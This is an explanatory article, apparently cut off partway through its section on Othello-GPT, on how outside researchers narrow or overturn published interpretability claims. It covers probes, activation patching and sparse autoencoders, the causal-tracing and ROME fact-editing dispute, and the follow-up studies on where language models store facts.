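# How Outside Researchers Correct Published Interpretability Claims

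## What an interpretability claim says and what outsiders need to test it

Interpretability is the part of machine-learning research that studies what happens inside neural networks. Engineers choose a network's architecture and training data, but training sets its millions or billions of internal numbers, and nobody writes down what those numbers do. Interpretability researchers try to work it out afterwards. An interpretability claim is a published statement about what a network represents, where, or by what mechanism, or about how well a method reveals any of this. Examples include "this layer represents whether a sentence is true" and "these five components carry out the addition".

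Later work has narrowed, reinterpreted or overturned some of the field's best-known claims, and much of it came from people who had no part in the original research. Here, "correction" means such later work. The form a correction can take depends on the kind of claim and on what the original team released. Understanding either point requires some knowledge of the networks themselves.

### Inside a transformer

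Most of the claims discussed here are about transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector, which is a list of numbers, for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with two parts, attention and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). Attention uses several units called attention heads, working in parallel, to move information between tokens. For example, it can add information from the vector for "dog" to the vector for "it" later in the sentence. The MLP then transforms each token's vector separately.

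Both parts add their output to the vector and leave the old contents in place. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, put this in one equation, here with slightly different letters:

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + a(ℓ) + m(ℓ)

Here h(ℓ) is a token's vector after layer ℓ, a(ℓ) is what attention adds, and m(ℓ) is what the MLP adds. So the vector after any layer equals the token's starting vector plus everything the layers so far have added. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, the network converts the final token's vector into a score, or logit, for every possible next token, and turns these scores into probabilities.

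An activation is the vector that the network computes at a given layer and token. Anyone who runs the network on their own machine can record an activation, or overwrite it and let the later layers continue from the new value. Interpreting an activation is harder. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that nothing in the architecture gives the individual coordinates of the residual stream a special role, so a property of the text may lie along a direction that mixes all of them. Such a property is usually called a "feature". Rai and colleagues give "animal", "pet" and "has four legs" as examples for the token "dog".

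### Probes, activation patching and sparse autoencoders

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways to look for features. Researchers can start with a human concept and search for the part of the network that corresponds to it, or they can start with the parts and ask what each one does.

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read a chosen property from activations. The researcher runs labelled texts through the network, records the activations at one layer, and trains the probe to predict the labels from them. A linear probe uses only a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates. For a yes-or-no property, it computes w·h + b, where h is the activation, and predicts "yes" when the result is above zero, so the weights w define a direction in activation space. A nonlinear probe adds a small network of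 its own. It can detect properties that a linear probe misses, but it may also do part of the computation that the researcher then credits to the network under study. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, describes a control for this, in which the researcher also trains the probe on random labels, which it can only memorise, and subtracts its accuracy on those from its accuracy on the real labels. In the experiments he reviews, the difference tended to be large for linear probes and small for nonlinear ones. The choice of probe can change a finding, as it did for Othello-GPT, a network trained on the moves of a board game.

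Activation patching tests what happens when an activation changes. Take the prompts "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is". The researcher runs the France prompt and saves its activations, then runs the Italy prompt and, at one chosen place, overwrites the activation with the saved one. If the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that place carries information that bears on the answer. In the form that Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, give, the score for a component k is

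Δ(k) = F(patched run) − F(unpatched run)

where both runs use the Italy prompt and F might be the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome". Many papers divide this by the whole difference in F between the France run and the Italy run, so that 0 means no effect and 1 means that the patch recovered everything. Values outside that range do occur, which complicates the reading. In a related test, ablation, the researcher replaces an activation with zeros or an average and checks whether the behaviour breaks.

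A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, starts from the activations and has no concept in view. It is a second network, which researchers train to rebuild each activation x from a few entries of a large dictionary of directions d₁, d₂, d₃ and so on:

x ≈ Σⱼ zⱼdⱼ, with only a few of the zⱼ different from zero

The dictionary usually has several times as many entries as x has coordinates. Training minimises

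‖x − Σⱼ zⱼdⱼ‖² + λ Σⱼ |zⱼ|

The first term measures the error in reconstructing x. The second penalizes the total size of the coefficients, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the weight of this penalty relative to the reconstruction error. Penalizing the number of nonzero coefficients would be more direct, but that number provides almost no gradient for training. The designers also fix the length of each dⱼ. Otherwise, the autoencoder could lower the penalty without becoming sparser by shrinking every z and lengthening every d.

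Each unit of the dictionary is called a latent. To find out what a latent stands for, researchers collect the texts on which it is most active and write a description, or have a language model write one. The training objective rewards sparse and accurate reconstruction and includes nothing about meaning. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that several different dictionaries can score about equally well on this objective.

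### Four kinds of claim

The weakest claim is that a network represents something, for instance that its activations at layer 12 represent sentiment. Researchers usually support this by showing that a probe is accurate on texts held back from training, or that a latent is active on texts that express the property. It would count against the claim if the probe failed on texts from another source, or if a probe did as well on random labels or on a network with random weights. Belinkov cites several studies in which probes decoded a good deal from random features. Low accuracy is weaker evidence against the claim than it seems, because a more flexible probe might still find the property.

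High probe accuracy does not show that the network uses the information the probe reads. In one experiment Belinkov describes, probes recovered a linguistic property even from networks whose training task did not require it. To test whether the network uses the information, a researcher can delete the probe's direction w from the activation h, replacing h with h − (h·w/‖w‖²)w, and see whether the output changes. If it changes, the deleted information probably mattered, provided that the deletion did not damage something else. If it does not, Barez and colleagues warn that the network may hold the same information in another form.

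A location claim also specifies where in the network something happens, for example that the MLPs in the middle layers hold the fact that Paris is the capital of France. The standard evidence is a map of patching scores, high in some places and low elsewhere. Lan and colleagues note that measuring probabilities instead of logits can change how the components rank, and that an unnatural corrupted prompt can produce spurious scores by causing activations unlike any the network normally computes. If the map changes with such choices, or if patching other places restores the answer equally well, that counts against the claim. A location claim should also lead to predictions that others can test.

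Mechanism claims describe how a network gets from input to output. In a much-studied example, many transformers continue a repeated sequence, predicting C after A B C A B. The proposed mechanism needs two attention heads. An earlier head copies each token's identity into the position after it, so the position of C also carries information about B. At the second B, a later head attends to the position carrying that information and raises the score of the token there, C. Researchers call a set of components and connections like this a circuit. They test whether it is necessary by removing it, which should break the behaviour, and whether it is sufficient by replacing everything else with uninformative activations, which should leave the behaviour intact. Small circuits seldom pass both tests cleanly. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit usually explains 60–80% of the variance in behaviour.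 Evidence against a proposed mechanism could be a different mechanism that fits the same outputs, a step that turns out not to happen, or inputs of the same kind on which the circuit fails.

Finally, some claims are about methods, such as the claim that sparse autoencoders recover the features a network really uses. Authors tend to support these claims with striking examples, a low reconstruction error, or a high auto-interpretability score, which measures how well a language model's written description of a latent predicts where that latent is active. Outsiders can test such a claim by applying the method to a null model, such as a random network, where there should be nothing to find. If the method scores as well there, the score is not evidence that it discovered anything. Outsiders can also weaken the claim by showing that a simpler baseline does the same job as well, or that a second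 training run yields a different dictionary. Doubts about a method matter more than doubts about the other kinds of claim, because they extend to every finding that relied on the method.

Researchers seldom state which kind of claim they are making, and they can easily word a weaker claim as a stronger one. Joshi and colleagues illustrate this with a chatbot's refusals of harmful requests. If a probe succeeds, researchers can say that refusal is decodable from a layer, and if an intervention succeeds, they can say that changing the activation there changes refusal on the prompts they tried. Neither result shows that they have found *the* refusal mechanism. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, the same team judged that about half could be read as claiming more than the evidence supported. That figure depends on treating verbs such as "encodes" as causal, which some authors may not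 intend, so it is a better measure of how far readers could be misled than of how often researchers were wrong.

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, checked whether papers state the assumptions that connect their evidence to their claims. For example, a patching result identifies a mechanism only if the patch does not activate a parallel pathway that is normally idle. None of the ten well-known papers they examined had a section listing such assumptions, although six discussed them in part. These results are weak evidence about the field's average, because Lin and Liu chose the ten papers by hand and a follow-up on 30 papers used titles and abstracts, where one wouldn't expect a list of assumptions. The results still help explain how outsiders find ways to challenge a claim, since an unstated assumption is often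 the easiest part to test.

### Reproduction, replication and the three outcomes

An outside researcher is someone who was not on the team that made the claim, even if that team later helps with the work or co-authors the result. Outsiders can attempt a reproduction, which reruns the original analysis on the original materials, or a replication, which tests the same claim with new data, a new model or new code. Usage varies across the sciences. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) requires new data for a replication, whereas Raff, Benaroch and colleagues (2024), in *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?*, count new code as enough, which suits a field where most of the decisions are in the code.

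A successful reproduction rules out misreported numbers and results that depended on a lucky run, but not a flawed design, which will reproduce perfectly. A failed replication doesn't necessarily mean the original study was wrong, since the new study may have found a real source of variation. *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research* (Semmelrock, Ross-Hellauer and colleagues, 2024) separates the outcome of an experiment, the analysis of that outcome, and the authors' interpretation of it. In interpretability, the gap between outcome and interpretation can be very wide, as an invented case illustrates.

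Suppose a team collects 10,000 film reviews, half of them positive, and trains a linear probe on a language model's activations at layer 12. The probe correctly classifies 93% of the reviews held back from training, compared with 50% with shuffled labels. The team concludes that the model represents sentiment at layer 12. An outside researcher downloads everything, reruns the experiment and also gets 93%.

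She then reads some of the reviews. Of the positive ones, 96% are about comedies, and of the negative ones, 96% are about horror films. So she gathers 1,000 new reviews, 250 for each combination of genre and sentiment. The original probe scores 50% for sentiment on these, which is chance. If she reads its answer "positive" as "comedy", it is right 97% of the time. A probe that recognised genre 97% of the time and ignored sentiment would have scored 0.96 × 0.97 + 0.04 × 0.03, or about 93%, on the original reviews, which is consistent with the original score. That score was accurate, but the probe was detecting genre, not sentiment. Shuffling the labels could not have exposed the problem, because it breaks their link with genre as well as with sentiment.

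Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, construct a similar example in which a neuron in a translation model seems to respond to doctors. In their toy training data, every doctor is male and every male is a doctor, so the neuron might just as well respond to men, and researchers couldn't tell which from more data of the same kind.

The claim in the film example is reinterpreted, because the result still holds but another description fits it better. If the probe had kept its 93% accuracy on the new film reviews but dropped to chance on restaurant reviews, the claim would have been narrowed, meaning that it holds for fewer inputs or models, or in a weaker sense, than first stated. If a probe on the same network with random weights had also reached 93%, the accuracy would not have depended on anything the model had learned. The claim that training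 had produced a representation of sentiment would then have been overturned, meaning that its evidence no longer supported it.

Which of these outcomes applies depends on exactly what the original team wrote. Suppose the outsider trains a new probe on her balanced reviews, and it classifies sentiment with 90% accuracy using a different direction. Then the claim "this direction represents sentiment" was false, but "the model represents sentiment at layer 12" was true, although the published evidence did not show it.

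### What a team can release

The outsider in this story could do all this because she had the materials. Semmelrock and colleagues use a four-step scale for what a machine-learning paper makes available: a description only, a description with code, a description with data, or all three. Outsiders testing an interpretability claim also need the trained network being studied and the instrument used to study it, which is often a trained network too.

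| Released | What an outsider can do with it |
|---|---|
| Paper only | Check whether the evidence fits the claim; derive predictions; rebuild the method from the description and try it on another model |
| Code | Find errors and unreported choices; see exactly what the training objective rewards; run the method on new data |
| Data, meaning prompts and labels | Look for confounds, duplicates and wrong labels; train a rival probe or a simpler baseline |
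| Model weights | Record activations on new inputs; patch or ablate other components; compare the trained network with a randomised copy |
| Trained probes or SAEs | Test the very directions or latents that the paper describes, on inputs its authors did not try |

The last row matters more than it may seem because the concepts an SAE recovers depend on its training data, as Lee and colleagues point out. An outsider who has to train a new SAE gets a different dictionary. If a latent from the paper then can't be found or doesn't behave as described, the original team can fairly answer that the outsider was testing a different latent.

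Evidence from elsewhere in AI suggests that sharing code does the most to help others reproduce a result. Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, tried to reproduce 22 highly cited papers from 2012 to 2016. They succeeded at least in part with 86% of those that shared both code and data, against 33% of those that shared only data. The sample is small, none of the papers studied the internals of language models, and teams that share code may be more careful in other ways. Still, the gap is large, and untidy or incomplete code was nearly as useful as good code.

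Conferences do not require any of this. NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, requires only "some reasonable avenue for reproducibility" in its paper checklist, which appears, for example, in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025). Researchers can meet this requirement by releasing code, giving detailed instructions, or providing access to a hosted model. Hosted access can be enough to check ordinary benchmark results, since an outsider can send in the same questions and count the right answers. It is usually not enough to test an interpretability claim, because an outsider who receives only text cannot see the residual stream, and so cannot train a probe or patch an activation. The outsider has to test the claim on another model whose weights are public.

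## Testing a prediction: does causal tracing show where to edit a fact?

If certain weights in a network store the fact that the Space Needle is in Seattle, those should be the best weights to change to make the network answer "Paris" instead. The best-known claim about where a network stores facts comes from Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They located facts with one method, changed them with another, and took the agreement between the two as confirmation. Their code and test data were public, which let outsiders examine that agreement more closely.

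### Causal tracing and ROME

Causal tracing is a form of activation patching that uses three runs of the same prompt. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle", and the researcher saves every activation. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens ("The Space Needle") before the first layer. The model loses information about the subject and usually gets the answer wrong. The third run starts with the same noise, but at one chosen token i and layer ℓ the researcher puts back the clean activation. The tracing effect is

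effect(i, ℓ) = P(Seattle | noise, clean activation at i, ℓ) − P(Seattle | noise)

A large effect means that this single activation carried enough information to bring the right answer back.

Meng and colleagues averaged the effect over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. The noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one activation, at layer 15 and the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 of those points. Activations in the top layers at the end of the prompt also had large effects, as expected, since the model's prediction is computed from them. The team then restored the MLP and attention outputs separately. At the last subject token, the MLP effect peaked at 6.6 points and the attention effect at 1.6.

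From this they proposed that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve what the model has learned about a subject when the model processes the subject's last token, and that attention in higher layers copies the result to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle layers could store a given fact equally well.

"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" tested the proposal with an editing method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). ROME treats one weight matrix in an MLP as a memory that turns a "key" vector, representing the subject, into a "value" vector, representing the information the model stores about it. The method first searches for a value vector that makes the model give the new answer, then changes the matrix so that the subject's key produces this value. The change has rank one, so it can shift the matrix's output along only one direction, by an amount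 that depends on how closely the input matches the key. Other subjects have different keys, so the edit should have little effect on them.

ROME got a combined score of 89.2 out of 100 on GPT-2 XL, while the best of the other methods got 66.9. The test used CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements that the team wrote for testing edits. The team also tried ROME at different layers and tokens. On average, edits were most successful at the last subject token, and they carried over best to rephrased prompts at around layer 18, within the range that tracing had identified. Meng and colleagues reported "strong correlations with the causal analysis" and concluded that they understood both where the model stores facts and how. For GPT-J, a model with 28 layers and 6 billion parameters, ROME edits layer 6 by default, based on averaged tracing results.

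### The same comparison, one fact at a time

Both sides of that comparison were averages over many facts. Averages can agree even when the facts behind them do not, as two invented facts show:

| | Layer 2 | Layer 6 | Layer 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing effect, fact A | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Tracing effect, fact B | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| **Average tracing effect** | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Edit success, fact A | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
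| Edit success, fact B | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| **Average edit success** | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.7 |

Tracing does not predict the best layer to edit for either fact, even though the two averages both peak at layer 6. Someone who followed the tracing results for each fact would edit A at layer 2 and B at layer 18, and would do worse both times than someone who always used layer 6. At layer 2, the two facts have very different tracing effects, but the edits work equally well.

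Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether real facts behave like this. None of them had worked on the original paper. They took about a tenth of CounterFact and kept the 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly, so that there was knowledge to locate. They traced each fact, then used ROME to replace it with a false one at each of nine layers (1, 5, 6, 9, 13, 17, 21, 25 and 28).

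They put both measurements on a scale with a maximum of 1. The rewrite score is the rise in the probability of the new answer, divided by the largest rise possible:

rewrite score = (p after − p before) / (1 − p before)

A rise from 0.02 to 0.51 therefore scores 0.5. For tracing, they divided the effect by the drop the noise caused. In their Space Needle example, GPT-J gave "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 without noise and 0.001 with it, so a restoration that brought it back to 0.462 would also score 0.5. They restored five neighbouring layers at a time and scored each layer by its largest effect across tokens.

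If causal tracing shows where to edit a fact, facts with a strong tracing effect at layer 6 should be the easiest to rewrite at layer 6. Hase and colleagues found a correlation of −0.13 between tracing effect and edit success at that layer, slightly opposite to the prediction, and correlations near zero at most other layers. For many facts, the tracing effect peaked well away from layer 6, at layers 1–3 or 16–20, but ROME at layer 6 still achieved an average rewrite score of 99%.

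They also measured how much of the variance in rewrite scores each factor explained (R², where 1 means all of it). The choice of layer alone gave an R² of 0.947, the tracing effect alone gave 0.016, and both together gave 0.948. Once the layer was known, tracing explained about another 0.1% of the variance.

These R² values are weaker evidence than they appear. ROME scored above 96% at every layer except the last, so the variance explained by layer probably comes mostly from the failure at layer 28. The regression errors that Hase and colleagues report imply that the scores had a standard deviation of about 0.32. The standard deviation would be 0.31 if layer 28 scored close to zero and the other eight layers scored about 0.98. Scores varied little among those eight layers, which left little for tracing or any other variable to predict.

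Their other measurements are better evidence because the choice of layer explains less of the variance in them, which leaves more for tracing to explain. With ordinary fine-tuning of a single layer, the choice of layer explained 0.756 of the variance in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 0.758. When they measured whether ROME's edits carried over to paraphrases, the choice of layer explained 0.279, and adding tracing raised this to 0.303. Even that small gain does not favour editing where the trace is strong. When they averaged the scores for rewriting, paraphrases and the effect on similar subjects, the average was somewhat negatively related to tracing at most layers.

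The result also held when they changed the dataset, switched to GPT-2 XL, restored ten layers at a time, used the original team's unscaled measures (where the correlation at layer 6 was −0.006), or counted only the effect at the last subject token. It held when they located facts by setting activations to zero instead. The result might still have arisen because most facts are spread over so many layers that any edit hits part of them, so they repeated the analysis on the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers. Tracing still added only 0.002 to the R².

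### Making the edit resemble the trace

Knowing where a fact is might help more with other edits, such as deleting it, than with writing in a new falsehood. Hase and colleagues therefore designed four other editing problems and tried each with ROME, its successor MEMIT (which spreads the change over several layers), and fine-tuning of one layer or five. The last column below gives the largest increase in R², across these methods, from adding tracing results to layer as a predictor.

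| Editing problem | Aim for the prompt "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in" | Most that tracing added |
|---|---|---|
| Error injection (the original problem) | Make "Sweden" more likely | 0.002 |
| Tracing reversal | Make the answer that the model gives under noise more likely | 0.015 |
| Fact erasure | Make "Spain" less likely | 0.003 |
| Fact amplification | Make "Spain" more likely | 0.011 |
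| Fact forcing | Make "Spain" more likely while noise hides the subject | 0.032 |

Fact forcing is almost identical to causal tracing, since it uses the same noisy input and aims for the same correct answer, but nobody would need such an edit in practice. It was the only type of edit for which tracing results had a clear positive relationship with editing success, and only with fine-tuning, where tracing explained about 3% more of the variance. Even there, always editing an MLP in the early-to-middle layers would have worked better than using the trace to choose a layer.

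Hase and colleagues compared the five problems and concluded that the noise was responsible for the relationship. Noise of this kind never occurs in training, and *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) warns that it may make the results unreliable. The paper also points out that restoring several layers together can inflate the peaks, because the layers may have a joint effect that none of them has alone. Part of the mismatch may therefore come from flaws in the tracing method, but setting activations to zero gave similar results, which suggests that these flaws are not the whole explanation.

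### What survived

Causal tracing had singled out the last subject token, and ROME does work better there on average than at other tokens. Hase and colleagues accept this, but note that a fact-by-fact comparison would be stronger evidence here too. They also still regard causal tracing as a reasonable way to find where activations carry information about a fact.

In their view, tracing a fact shows where the information passes through the network on a given prompt, but editing it requires knowing where a change to the weights will most influence the answer, and these places can differ. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so a strong enough addition at one layer may override what five or ten others have contributed. They sum up this hypothesis as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

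This is close to the original conjecture that the middle layers are interchangeable. If they are, a successful edit at layer 6 is not evidence that the fact was stored there before the edit. Neither team has shown that the conjecture is true, and they interpret the same 2021 paper by Zhao and colleagues in opposite ways. Meng and colleagues cite it as showing that exchanging layers changes a transformer's behaviour very little, while Hase and colleagues cite it as showing that arbitrary swaps do great damage.

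The correction overturned the claim that successful edits confirm the layers found by tracing, because edits succeed about as well where tracing finds little. The tracing maps are still valid as measurements, but they describe how information flows better than where it is stored. Hase and colleagues thank Kevin Meng and David Bau for discussing the methods and conclusions with them, so the two had a chance to object before publication, though they may not have agreed.

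### Is a successful edit evidence of location?

Many researchers besides Meng's team have used edits to support claims about where something is located in a model. They edit a candidate location and count it as evidence for the claim if the model's behaviour changes as expected. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) tested how strong this evidence is by editing randomly chosen locations in the same way.

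Wang and Veitch studied truthfulness. An earlier method, inference-time intervention, trains a probe on each of the 1,024 attention heads in a 7-billion-parameter model and picks the 16 heads where the probes best distinguish true answers from false ones. It then pushes the outputs of those heads in the "true" direction as the model generates text. Wang and Veitch first repeated this intervention and compared it with the same intervention on 16 random sets of 16 heads. The chosen heads did much better (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸).

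But the comparison was unfair to the random heads. The method computes the direction of the push from the same activations as the probes, so a head with a poor probe also gets a poor push. Wang and Veitch replaced the push with the best edit they could find, training a small change to the heads being tested so that the model favoured truthful answers. With this edit the chosen heads did about as well as fine-tuning the whole model, but the random heads often did just as well. Without that comparison, the chosen heads' result would have seemed like excellent evidence that they were the right ones to edit.

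They then limited the edit to one head at a time. Of 24 heads picked at random, five matched full fine-tuning, and none of the five had high probe accuracy. The other 19 did not match it, so location still matters somewhat. But because several unrelated heads each work, we can't identify any one of them as the place where the model stores truthfulness.

Wang and Veitch's result covers one model and one behaviour, and it concerns attention heads, whereas ROME edits MLPs. They also found that the probe-selected heads had a slight advantage on multiple-choice scores, so those heads may be special in some weaker sense. Their reasoning still applies to ROME, which also uses optimisation to find its new value vector. A method that searches for whatever produces the desired answer may be able to produce it by editing any of many places. That would help explain why ROME scored above 96% at all but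 one of the layers tested in GPT-J. Anyone who offers an edit as evidence for a location should at least report what the best edit at random locations achieves.

### The dispute over knowledge neurons

Researchers also dispute what such edits change. The "knowledge neuron" thesis holds that MLP weights work as a memory from which the model recalls facts. Dai and colleagues coined the term in 2022 and traced individual facts to two to five MLP neurons. ROME rests on a more elaborate version of this idea. In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024), Niu, Liu and colleagues argued that these methods find something shallower than knowledge.

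They began by applying the search for knowledge neurons to grammar. In the language model BERT, they found one neuron for the singular words "this" and "that" and another for the plural "these" and "those". They could localize grammar as easily as facts, and in the same layers. When they switched off the plural neuron, plural words became less likely, including some that weren't used in the search, such as "several". "Scattered" also became less likely. It can correctly describe a singular noun, as in "scattered rioting", but it occurs more often with plural nouns, which suggests that the neuron responds to which words appear together and not to a grammatical rule. Editing the neurons also had little effect on the model's choices, reversing at most 5.2% of its predictions.

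ROME changes predictions far more reliably, so Niu and colleagues instead checked what else its edits changed. They edited GPT-2 XL to name Rome as the capital of Canada. The edited model did so, but it completed "Rome is the capital of" with Italy. After another edit, the model recommended a lawyer for a toothache but still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain". On larger sets of such cases, ROME scored much lower on reversed statements and synonyms than on the edited statements themselves.

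The failure on reversed statements is weaker evidence than it may seem. Meng and colleagues had already listed it as a limitation and explained that the model stores the two directions separately, so changing both takes two edits. If so, the edit did change the memory, but only one of two entries. The failure on synonyms is harder to explain this way, because the statement runs in the same direction and only the wording of the subject differs. This failure narrows the claim about what ROME changes from a fact to an association with particular words. Whether such an association counts as "knowledge" depends partly on the definition, and Niu and colleagues use a demanding one drawn from philosophy.

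They also reran causal tracing and found no separation between an early MLP site and a late attention site for grammar or for many facts. They agree with Hase and colleagues on this, but object to that paper's broader suggestion that understanding a model's mechanisms may not always help anyone change its behaviour. They think the problem is looking only at MLP weights and that an account of the whole circuit, including attention, would be more useful, but their paper does not test this.

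### Locating a mechanism instead of an effect on the output

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) did test something close to it in *Mechanistic Unlearning*. They divide localization methods into two groups. Causal tracing and similar methods rank components by their effect on the final answer. Methods in the second group identify the steps by which a model recalls a fact, then find the components that carry out one of those steps. For facts about athletes, earlier research had described a lookup step, in which MLPs add the athlete's sport to the residual stream, and a later extraction step, which turns that information into an answer. Guo and colleagues expected output-based methods to pick out mostly extraction components, where an edit might block one route to the fact without removing the fact itself.

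They used three newer models, Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. To find the lookup layers, they trained probes to read an athlete's sport from each layer and selected the layers where accuracy rose steeply. They then fine-tuned only the MLPs in those layers to make the model assign the wrong sport to 16 or 64 athletes. They did the same with components chosen by causal tracing, with random components and with the whole model. The lookup, tracing and random selections had equal numbers of parameters.

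The difference appeared when the researchers tested the facts indirectly. In multiple-choice questions, a format not used for the edit, the models edited at the lookup layers gave the new answer more than 40% more often than the others. The researchers then retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. Models edited using causal tracing recovered as much as 63% of the supposedly forgotten information, compared with about 20% for those edited at the lookup layers. A probe could also still read the original sport almost perfectly from the early layers of models edited using causal tracing.

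These results partly support both sides. Guo and colleagues confirm the doubts about causal tracing, since edits guided by output-based methods often did no better than updating the entire model. But editing the lookup layers worked better, which suggests that the negative finding applies to one type of localization rather than to localization in general. Guo and colleagues also included random selections, the kind of control that Wang and Veitch call for.

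However, Hase's team mainly tested whether the new answer appears, while Guo's team mainly tested whether the old one is gone. The evidence for the lookup layers is also uneven. Editing them had only a slight advantage when the task was to change every player of one sport, and the retraining test was informative for only one of the tasks, because in the others the facts came back too easily or not at all. Finding the lookup step also takes a lot of manual analysis.

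This debate is hard to settle because nobody knows where a model trained in the usual way keeps a fact. Treating one localization method's output as the truth and scoring other methods against it would be circular, as *LACUNA* (2026) points out, because it would measure only whether the methods agree. *LACUNA* provides a testbed whose designers choose which parameters will store certain information before the model sees it, so methods for locating or removing that information have a known target. The paper also cites a 2025 finding that success in unlearning does not depend on targeting the parameters that localization methods select, so the more hopeful conclusion of Guo and colleagues remains in dispute.

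### Later tests on newer models

The claim about the last subject token has replicated well. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) traced facts in Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B and in two diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream, which fill in masked words in any order rather than left to right. The early-to-middle MLPs at the last subject token stood out in all four models, but the effect was much weaker in the diffusion models. For the facts each model was most confident about, restoring the best position recovered 86% of the lost probability in Llama and 31% in LLaDA.

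Edits to the diffusion models also worked best at that token. The best layers for editing only partly overlapped with those identified by tracing, so Park and Jo chose their layers by trying them out.

The layers that causal tracing identifies have proved less stable than the tokens. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) reports that causal tracing placed the Eiffel Tower's location at layer 16 for one prompt, layer 12 for a second wording and layer 20 for a third. These are only a few examples, but someone choosing a single layer to edit would get three different recommendations. The peak layer also depends on the kind of knowledge. In *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), formulas and descriptions of a rule peaked in earlier layers than particular instances of it. Further training can also move the peak. In *Moir* (2026), it was at layer 8 in the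 base Qwen3 model and at layer 14 in the developers' instruction-tuned version.

Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) followed up most directly on the choice of layer in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*. They edited facts at every layer of GPT-2 XL, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-3-12B to find the best layer for each fact, then compared this with using one fixed layer for all facts. The fixed layer was nearly as good. On CounterFact with GPT-2 XL, it reached 98.7% accuracy on the edited prompts, against 100% for the best layer per fact. Good layers differed between models but varied little between datasets. These results are what the invented table above would suggest, and they fit the finding in GPT-J that editing success depends on the layer rather than on the individual fact's trace.

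Datta and colleagues found that causal tracing chose better layers than chance did, so averaged traces give some insight into where to edit. But tracing often did worse than the alternatives. On a set of biographical facts, the layer chosen by tracing gave GPT-2 XL an accuracy of 69%, compared with 75% for a gradient-based method and 83% for the best fixed layer. Averaged across datasets and editing methods on that model, the gradient method beat tracing by only about 2% in overall score, which may be why many researchers see little reason to switch.

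Some papers, such as *Moir*, still use tracing to select which layers to edit. Others use it as a first step and then test whether it picked the right layers. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) reproduced the tracing maps on Gemma-2-2B and also compared eight candidate ranges of layers by making the same 1,000 edits in each. Such a check need not take much longer than tracing. On GPT-2 XL, Datta and colleagues found that tracing sometimes took about as long as trying every layer.

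## Changing the description: Othello-GPT's board from nonlinear to linear

An outside researcher took the original team's network, looked for almost the same information under a different label, and found that a representation that had seemed nonlinear was linear. This correction changed how the representation was described, whereas the dispute over causal tracing was about whether a claim led to correct predictions.

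### A board the network never sees

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the player's own colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. One move can change discs several tiles away, so working out a tile's current colour from a list of moves takes some work.

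In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained Othello-GPT, an 8-layer transformer, on lists of Othello moves. Each token stood for the tile where a player had placed a disc. The network received no rules and no board, and was trained only to predict the next move. One version was trained on 20 million synthetic games of random legal moves, and another on a much smaller set of championship games. The synthetic version's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time. Memorised games can't explain this, because a version whose training data left out one of the four possible opening moves did almost as well (0.02%).

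To find out whether the network kept track of the board, the team trained probes to read from its activations whether each tile was black, white or empty. Always answering "empty" would have been wrong about 47% of the time. The lowest error rates at any layer were:

| Probe | Network with random weights | Network trained on synthetic games |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 20.4% |
| Nonlinear (one hidden layer) | 25.4% | 1.7% |

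The linear probe did little better on the trained network than on the random one. The nonlinear probe did far better on the trained network, and its failure on the random one showed that it was not computing the board from the moves by itself.

Li and colleagues then tested whether the network used this information. They picked a tile and ran gradient descent on the activation until the nonlinear probe classified the tile as the other colour. They repeated this at each later layer, because those layers could otherwise restore the old board from earlier information. Then they compared the network's top N predictions with the N legal moves on the altered board, counting both illegal moves included and legal moves left out. The network averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without the intervention. The method worked even for boards that no legal game could produce (0.06 errors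 against 2.59).

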